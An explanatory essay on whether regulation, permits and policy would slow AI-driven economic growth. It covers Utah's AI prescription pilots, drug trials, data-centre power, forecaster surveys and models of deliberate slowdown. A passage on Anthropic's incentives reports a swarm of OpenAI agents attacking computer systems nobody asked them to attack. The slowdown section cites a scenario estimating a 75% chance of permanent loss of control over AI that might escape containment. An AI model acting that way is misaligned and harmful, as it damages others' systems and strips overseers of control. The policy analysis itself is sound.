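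The medical profession has resisted. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Nobody had consulted them about it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused a day later because doctors were still approving every renewal. Their review made the pilot safe, but it also meant the AI had not yet replaced any doctor's decision.

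Patients could save a good deal. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. But the pilots exclude controlled substances, unstable patients and emergencies. Mild acne and routine renewals account for very little of American health care spending, so even if the pilots succeeded completely, they would barely affect GDP unless the state extended the waivers to much more of medicine.

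### Clinical trials

AI has shortened the work that comes before clinical trials far more than the trials themselves. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for a disease that scars the lungs and to design a drug for it. It chose a candidate drug in about 18 months, which usually takes several years. The drug then entered ordinary human trials. In one trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. This is promising, but the trial had too few patients to show that the drug works.

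A 2024 review in *Drug Discovery Today* found that 80 to 90% of drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, about the same share as for other drugs. Only about ten drugs had reached the second phase. The AI systems that designed them are now old, so newer drugs may do better.

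An industry analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020 found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% succeeded. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months of accepting it, so a faster decision could save less than a year. Companies spend most of the time designing trials, finding patients and waiting for results. The main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab treated each patient for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly. A careful company would have waited about as long even if no rule required it.

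If AI cut the work before trials from five years to two, total development time would fall from 15.5 years to 12.5, or by about a fifth. AI can also help find suitable patients, write reports and predict how each patient would have fared on a placebo, which lets researchers run somewhat smaller trials. So far there is little evidence that any of this has reduced the average length or cost of trials. Choosing better drugs might help more. If 16% of candidates succeeded instead of 8%, companies would spend about half as much on trials for each approved drug, with no change in the law.

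### Electricity for data centres

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it had too few finished buildings with power. A data centre can't open until it has chips, a site, permits and electricity.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power stations completed in recent years typically took nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to producing power, compared with less than two for those completed in 2008. The cause is only partly legal. Grid operators have to study each project's effects, developers argue about who pays for new lines, and someone then has to build them. Many applications are also speculative, and most developers eventually withdraw.

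Residents hold up data centres too. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. These totals overstate the loss, because a developer who fails in one county can often build in another.

Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first data centre in Memphis in about four months in 2024. It ran gas turbines there without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary generators were exempt, and the county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. Other companies build in Texas, buy power from existing nuclear plants or agree to use less electricity when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply another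 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, so part of the shortage comes from how grids plan for peaks.

Developers who generate power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they still have to wait for turbines. At the end of 2025 the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year, so filling them would take about four years. Large transformers took about two and a half years to arrive, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. If a permit takes five years and a turbine ordered at the same time takes four, abolishing the permit saves only one year.

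China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly eight times as much as the United States. Its AI companies are short of advanced chips rather than electricity, partly because of American export controls. Despite delays in the United States, spending there on AI computing more than doubled in 2025, by the estimate given earlier.

### Software, where few rules apply

Almost nobody needs a licence to write software, and a firm can start using a new coding system the day it comes out. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Coding agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks, had been on general sale for less than two years.

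Useful output has almost certainly risen by much less than 45 times, since some of the extra code may be tests, experiments and versions that nobody keeps. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in 2025 that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35% of the time between an idea and a launch. If coding and testing take 30% of that time and become 45 times as fast, a project still takes 71% as long as before, so the same team finishes about 1.4 times as many projects. The gain at Anthropic could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 70% and each engineer can run several projects at once.

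In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That was still far below Claude's share of the code. People chose most of the problems and judged the results.

Ordinary companies had a similar experience with weaker tools. In 2025 the analytics firm Faros AI found that teams using AI heavily completed 98% more code changes but took 91% longer to review them, and it saw no clear improvement for companies as a whole. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Today's systems are so much better that neither result is a good guide to the present gain, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on programmers' own estimates of their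 speed.

No law requires these code reviews. Companies do them because faulty code is expensive, so checking has become the weak link, much as Jones and Tonetti's model would predict.

Light regulation is only part of the reason coding agents spread so quickly. A company can give an agent to every programmer without buying a vehicle or waiting for an electrical transformer, and it can reverse many mistakes within minutes. Mining trucks are also free of road-traffic law, but after 16 years only about 2,000 were driverless. If construction and transport are more like mining than software, repealing their rules would let AI in, but it could still take decades to spread.

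## Whether restrictions would last if the gains were very large

Rules can hold growth down for decades only if governments keep them as their economic cost rises. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would. They think AI regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they would count it as blocked only if growth stayed near its usual rate for several decades, not if it were delayed by five years.

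They describe three ways regulation could slow growth. A government could restrict very large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce new AI models. It could ban AI from certain activities, such as unsupervised work in courtrooms or hospitals, so people would remain a bottleneck there. Or courts could interpret copyright so broadly that developers could not use the data they need.

Erdil and Besiroglu also give three reasons why such rules would probably fail. Countries that fear one another want the best AI for their armed forces. The gain in output could be so large that governments would be tempted to repeal the rules and companies to evade them. And training keeps getting cheaper, so more people could do it. If a machine could eventually learn with as few resources as a human brain, enforcing a ban on training would be like keeping track of every child born in the world.

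In its plain-language summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI accepts that the right rules could "substantially slow or even halt rapid advances in AI systems".

### Training has become cheaper

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could for some time enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 calculations, because runs that large are hard to hide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total.

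Developers have since improved their models without runs that large. GPT-5 used less computing in its main training phase than its predecessor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A legal limit at 10^27 would not have applied to any of those models.

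Falling computing requirements support the argument about cost. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that imply the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so it falls tenfold in two and a half to four and a half years. A fixed limit on the number of calculations therefore allows more capable AI every year, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady.

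But falling costs weaken limits on developing AI much more than limits on using it. A company might train a forbidden model in secret, but it could not secretly run the model on the enormous scale needed to double a country's output. At the $15,000 per digital worker used earlier, 100 million digital workers would need $1.5 trillion of hardware, along with buildings and power stations.

### A large gain does not always defeat a rule

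Anthropic's recent behaviour suggests that the incentive to keep going is strong. On 12 September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By then, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding shows how much speed the company would have to give up, but not whether it will slow down, because METR was already at work when the essay came out.

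Still, some rules last even though they keep a country much poorer. Incomes in South Korea are roughly 30 times as high as in North Korea, and North Korea's government has kept its economic system for decades despite that example across the border. The people who could change the system would probably lose power if they did. Whether a rule lasts therefore depends less on what the country would gain from changing it than on what the people in charge of it stand to gain or lose.

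Restrictions on AI could also create their own defenders. In the earlier example of a law that reserves a quarter of all tasks for people, workers in those tasks end up with 16 times their old income. They would have a strong motive to protect the law and plenty of money to lobby for it. The other three-quarters of the workforce might want it repealed if they couldn't get into the reserved jobs, but they might also fear that repeal would leave nobody with a job.

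### Rivalry between countries

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He had just ordered the government to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that China was not keen on a slowdown either. Beijing dismissed the American proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

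The Chinese objection has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to slow down only if China does not overtake the United States, so he also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan for China to slow down more than the United States.

The rivalry that makes countries reluctant to restrict their own AI also leads them to restrict each other's. American export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, but they have had gaps and changed over time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department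 moved to close that loophole on 16 November.

A short slowdown may be possible even without China's agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the leading country stopped improving its AI, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, the leading country could hold back on its own for a while, but rivalry would limit how long.

One country outside the restrictions could be enough to raise world growth sharply. Suppose a country with 1% of world output, about the share of Saudi Arabia, let AI do everything and doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would pass 30% in about six years. If the country grew by only 30% a year, world growth would take about 15 years to reach 10%. A small country would need vast imports of chips, equipment and materials to grow this fast. The large economies could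 probably stop it by refusing to sell, but they would have to agree to do so.

### What happened to earlier restrictions

To keep its lead in manufacturing, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu, citing the historian David Jeremy, describe how people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

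This is good evidence about export controls but weaker evidence about rules a country applies to itself, because Britain never tried to stop its own mills from using the machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like the control of nuclear weapons than like the regulation of nuclear power. Nuclear weapons spread despite the controls, and nine countries now have them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and alliances probably kept many countries from acquiring them, so a similar system for AI could have a large effect. Its effect on growth would be much smaller if the United States and China, which together produce over 40% of world output, kept developing AI.

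Many countries restricted nuclear power successfully. Italy voted against it in 1987 and closed its reactors, and Germany shut its last ones in April 2023. The United States licensed no new reactors for more than 30 years after 1978, partly because construction costs were high and demand for electricity grew slowly. France, by contrast, now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, but this put little pressure on Germany, which could burn coal and gas or import electricity.

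The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Few passengers benefited from supersonic flight. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic, yet only 14 ever entered airline service, which suggests that cost would have kept the market small even without the ban.

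The European Union approved almost no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The United States, Brazil and Argentina grow such crops widely. Europe's restriction on growing them has lasted because shoppers saw little benefit in growing them at home and livestock farmers could import modified soya from those countries. The crops therefore still enter Europe's food supply.

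| Restriction | Who wanted the activity | Harm from one country defecting | How easy to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting British machines and skills | Foreign manufacturers and emigrants | Competition for British mills | Hard | Failed |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | A military threat | Fairly easy | Slowed the spread |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and some governments | Very little | Very easy | Held in some countries |
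| Supersonic flight over land | Airlines and a few passengers | Almost none | Impossible to miss | Held for 50 years |
| Growing modified crops in Europe | Seed companies and some farmers | Cheaper imports | Fairly easy | Held for growing, not importing |

Restrictions lasted where most voters gave up little and were not seriously harmed when another country did not comply. Being able to detect violations helped but did not ensure that restrictions lasted, since inspectors can find uranium plants and some countries still built bombs.

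By these standards, limits on developing AI have poor prospects because a country that defects could gain a military advantage, as with nuclear weapons. Many limits on using AI are more like the rules on nuclear power. If Minnesota keeps robotaxis off its roads and Arizona allows them, Arizona does not become a threat to Minnesota. Limits on use are also easier to enforce for physical work. Police can see that a car has no driver, but it is hard to tell whether an accountant did the work or just signed what AI produced.

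No restriction in the table blocked a gain anywhere near as large as the one Erdil and Besiroglu imagine. Giving up nuclear power might have raised electricity bills somewhat. A rule that kept a country's income at a fifth of its neighbour's would face far more pressure, so the fact that past rules lasted a long time is only moderate evidence that similar ones would last.

### The direction of policy in 2026

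American politicians moved during the year towards rules on how companies build AI. They changed much less about where people may use it.

Republicans had first tried to stop states from passing any AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered officials to withhold broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that by June this effort had stalled in the courts.

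On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the House. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for outside audits every six months, and they would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* contrasts the bill with a Senate draft from March that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it.

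The House draft would leave states in control of how AI is used. New York could still require a driver in every taxi, and every state could still license its doctors.

By September a different group of senators was considering a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The draft would also let the government block the release of a dangerous model, though the developer could challenge the decision in court.

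Trump preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, who promised internal safety controls, outside audits and supervision by a committee of each company's board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, but IANS reports that it includes wording that turning the promises into law "may make sense" over time.

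The midterm elections on 3 November made stricter laws more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trahan is now rewriting a later version of the House bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. But Trump can use his veto to block any bill without a two-thirds majority in both houses.

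Europe already has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that would cover human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

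In their proposals, the AI companies have gone further than most governments. In September Amodei suggested independent evaluators inside each company, shared limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with China. According to Alberto, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a law setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". It welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents.

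The companies have not agreed on what to limit. OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular skills. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models barely improved on it in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from that further training. According to IT之家, Kaplan noted that GPT-4.5 does better on the measure than o3, a much more capable model, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

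None of these measures would hold growth near 3% for decades. The audits and safety plans might delay a new model by months, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The sector regulation that Dourado blames could hold growth down for longer, but the year's AI bills do not change it.

### The argument for going slower on purpose

Whether restrictions will last is a separate question from whether they should. A rule that lowers growth can leave people better off if it prevents an irreversible disaster.

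In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, so it does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the possible harm grows with the technology's power, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because adopting it too early could do more harm. Companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the harm.

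Charles Jones weighs growth against extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a simple example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time, after which incomes stay where they are and the danger ends. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < 10% / 1% = 10

Jones starts this ratio at 6. It rises while AI runs, because richer people have more to lose and gain less from extra income. If a 10% rise in income always adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are roughly 50 times as rich and have accepted a total extinction risk of one in three. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. People who agree on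 the forecast of growth and danger can therefore reach very different conclusions about when to stop.

A regulator also has to choose how to slow AI down. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, compare two ways of learning about a technology's dangers. People can expand its use and see what happens, which may cause damage they can't reverse, or they can wait, which postpones the benefits. The regulator in their model doesn't know how much the developer has learned or exactly what the developer wants, only that the developer is more willing to take risks than society is.

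In that situation, the rule with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the developer can expand the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A developer that stays below it has probably seen some reason for caution, and since it likes risk more than the public does, the public benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the cap should be. They consider the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because later models did little serious harm and taught researchers a lot.

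*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the drawbacks of a limit. Its scenario covers the 18 months that AI might need to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. If development continues at full speed in this scenario, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. A regulator wants to keep that risk below about 5% in any month without delaying development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up.

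Without safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. It could meet both targets only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, since 17 is about 57% of 30.

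The company could work only on safety for a year and then repeat its original development plan. Because its computing power quadruples each year, repeating the plan would take an eighth of it instead of half, and the company could use the rest for more safety research. Even if that research were only about 70% as productive as assumed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had.

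That would be a very good bargain if the numbers were right, but they come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which is unusually worried about AI, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The loss also covers only the company's AI services, and Gan does not estimate what other industries would lose while waiting for better AI.

### What delay would cost

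A delay in fast growth lowers output for as long as the fast growth continues. If AI would raise world growth from 3% to 10% a year and the change comes a year late, output is then about 6% lower than it would have been without the delay. If AI would raise growth to 30%, output is about 21% lower. The delay doesn't change the doubling time once fast growth begins, but each doubling comes later.

Some losses would be permanent, because people would die before a cure arrived. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could prevent. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Clinical trials would probably make the cures take longer than he expects, but even a small speed-up would save many lives. Jones finds that people should accept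 considerably more danger from AI if it would also help them live longer.

Delay can make a disaster more likely. In Gan's scenario, a company that develops AI more slowly spends more months running models that might escape its control. If safety research achieves nothing during those months, requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work raises the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. Making them do their research with older models raises it by about 17 points. Chips could also pile up during a pause and make progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. Delay helps most when researchers can use the time well, which is why Amodei supports slowing down now but thinks it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

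These arguments for caution mainly support limits on developing AI. An AI system that escapes human control in a laboratory is dangerous whether or not hospitals may use it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also supports keeping AI out of the riskiest uses until people know more, much as Utah makes doctors check AI's first prescriptions. But it doesn't justify banning apartment buildings or requiring an extra crew member on freight trains. Rules like those delay the benefits of AI without giving anyone more time to make it safe.

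## What forecasters, markets and growth statistics show

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 560 people how fast the American economy would be growing around 2030 and 2050. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

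Everyone estimated how likely each of three levels of AI was by the end of 2030. They then forecast growth at each level and gave an overall forecast that allowed for all three.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive anywhere that people can | 47% |
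| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days | 14% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how much people would use it. Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could delay its use. The growth forecasts therefore include whatever legal delays each respondent expected.

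The slow scenario already seems to underestimate AI progress in software. The METR figures quoted earlier suggest that by mid-2026 the best models could do roughly the programming that the scenario describes for the end of 2030.

### Modest growth even with very capable AI

These are the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid AI, 2030 | Rapid AI, 2050 | Years to double at the last rate |
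|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20 |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 13 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 18 |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 16 |

At the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%, output doubles in 28 years. Rapid progress in AI would shorten that to 20 years and make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in the overall forecast. This would be a big gain, but the United States grew about that fast from 1992 to 2001.

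Economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest. Their 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s ran from 1%, which would double the economy in 70 years, to 7%, which would double it in ten. A quarter of the AI experts thought rapid progress would most likely lead to growth of 10% or more. Every group's median was far below 30%, the threshold for explosive growth.

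This is partly because economists expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. Output per hour would grow by 4% a year, but GDP by only 3.5%.

Economists also expect firms to adopt AI slowly. They forecast that generative AI will assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, or with 24% if progress is rapid. Even 24% is surprisingly low for AI that is better than people at most tasks and costs no more. The measure leaves out work that AI does without anyone's help, but the forecast still implies that something other than capability would keep AI out of most jobs.

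### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
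| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. They disagree far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about what level AI will reach.

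The raw forecasts show why. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by little more than 0.1 points. The middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

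This finding is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If two economists agree about 2030, but one expects robots to do nearly all physical work by 2040 and the other expects progress to stall, the method treats their disagreement about AI after 2030 as a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also combine software and robotics, so people could imagine different mixtures of the two. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in software than in robots.

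A second group of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist in that group gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. If it happened, they expected growth of 3% around 2030 and 4% around 2050, similar to the main survey. The two groups were made up of different people, so the higher probability doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

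### How often economists mention regulation

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing, and Karger and colleagues identified the most common themes using language models and their own reading. For GDP, economists most often wrote about AI's effect on productivity, past growth rates, slow adoption, economic and political headwinds, extreme outcomes, and an ageing or shrinking workforce. Regulation was not among these themes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, includes shortages of energy, chips and data centres among the main reasons, but not regulation.

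Karger and colleagues reprint nine full explanations of GDP forecasts, two of which mention regulation. Both are by economists with unusually high forecasts, and both also mention the time firms need to reorganise. The nine were chosen for the quality of their arguments, so they can't show how common a view is. Some economists may also have treated legal delays as part of slow adoption, or had permits in mind when they wrote about power plants that take years to build.

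One economist expected that many people would still be working in 2050 because rules would protect their jobs or because patients would prefer human doctors. Such rules resemble the earlier example in which the law reserves a share of all tasks for people.

One of the survey's policy questions comes closer to testing the effect of looser rules. It concerned a federal programme that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI and speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and the power plants they need. Economists thought the programme would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. They would probably have expected more if they had seen permits as the main obstacle. But the programme would not change zoning, medical licensing or any of the other rules on using AI, and its effect by 2030 is weak evidence about later decades.

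### A superforecaster who expected 32% growth

Peter McCluskey, whose criticism of the weak-link model appears earlier, took part as a superforecaster. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he reports giving rapid progress a 49% chance in the follow-up survey and forecasting growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, which would double output every two and a half years. His 80% range ran from 11% to 85%, and even the low end was well above the economists' optimistic case.

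McCluskey thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten, partly because respondents stayed too close to past growth rates. The survey's website displayed those rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the answers. One superforecaster, for example, predicted fusion power, AI far beyond human ability by 2035, and an economy limited only "by the laws of physics". To forecast growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the same person roughly doubled the American growth rate from 1949 to 1969, arriving at 10.4%.

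He also objects to separating what AI can do from how fast firms adopt it, because capable AI could start new companies and do most of the work in them. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on how long electricity took to spread. The argument applies less to legal and physical delays, which the new companies would face too.

McCluskey suspects that the AI employees who agreed to take part were those who had seen the least impact from AI. Only 30 of the 2,209 people in the industry whom Karger and colleagues had listed completed the survey, so this is possible. But the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because someone who finds AI unimportant has little reason to spend eight hours on the survey. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region barely changed them, but that can't correct for any effect of people's opinions about AI on whether they took part.

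Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July. They badly underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than they did. But nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how AI that can do most human work would affect GDP.

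### Forecasts by institutions

Official forecasts are lower still. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine forecasts for the late 2020s by government agencies, banks and other organisations. Eight predicted growth of 1.9 to 2.1% a year, and the White House budget office predicted 2.8%. Two forecasts for the late 2040s put growth at 1.3% and 1.6%, which would double output in 54 and 44 years. The economists' 2.5% is about a percentage point above those two forecasts, even though it looks like a continuation of the past.

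Estimates of AI's contribution vary more. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would slowly raise the level of American output, by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade, enough to shorten a 35-year doubling time to about 33 years if it lasted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. On top of 2% growth, that would mean a doubling time of 21 to 29 years.

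Like Acemoglu's, these estimates give little weight to the possibility that AI will replace workers altogether or speed up research. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question closer to that scenario, on whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted. But the forecasts are weak evidence, because forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

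### American growth in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The economy grew by about 1.1% over the three months, and the annual rate is how much it would grow if it kept up that pace for a year. If growth stayed at that rate, output would double in 16 to 17 years. Growth in the previous quarter was 2.2%.

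A similar burst of growth a year earlier did not last. Growth fell from 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.5% in the fourth, according to official figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

Much of the latest growth came from consumers, whose spending rose at a 4.2% rate. Business spending on equipment rose at a 21.8% rate, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), and much of that was for AI. Some of the apparent strength came from a change in measurement. BEA first estimated growth at 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that revised software prices were the main reason the investment figure increased. When statisticians conclude that software was cheaper than they thought, the same spending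 counts as more software.

Spending on building AI raises GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, but it adds to growth only while the spending keeps increasing. If a country's spending on domestically made data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP, that adds about a percentage point to growth in the year of the increase. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to growth the next year, so any lasting increase in growth has to come from what people do with the data centres.

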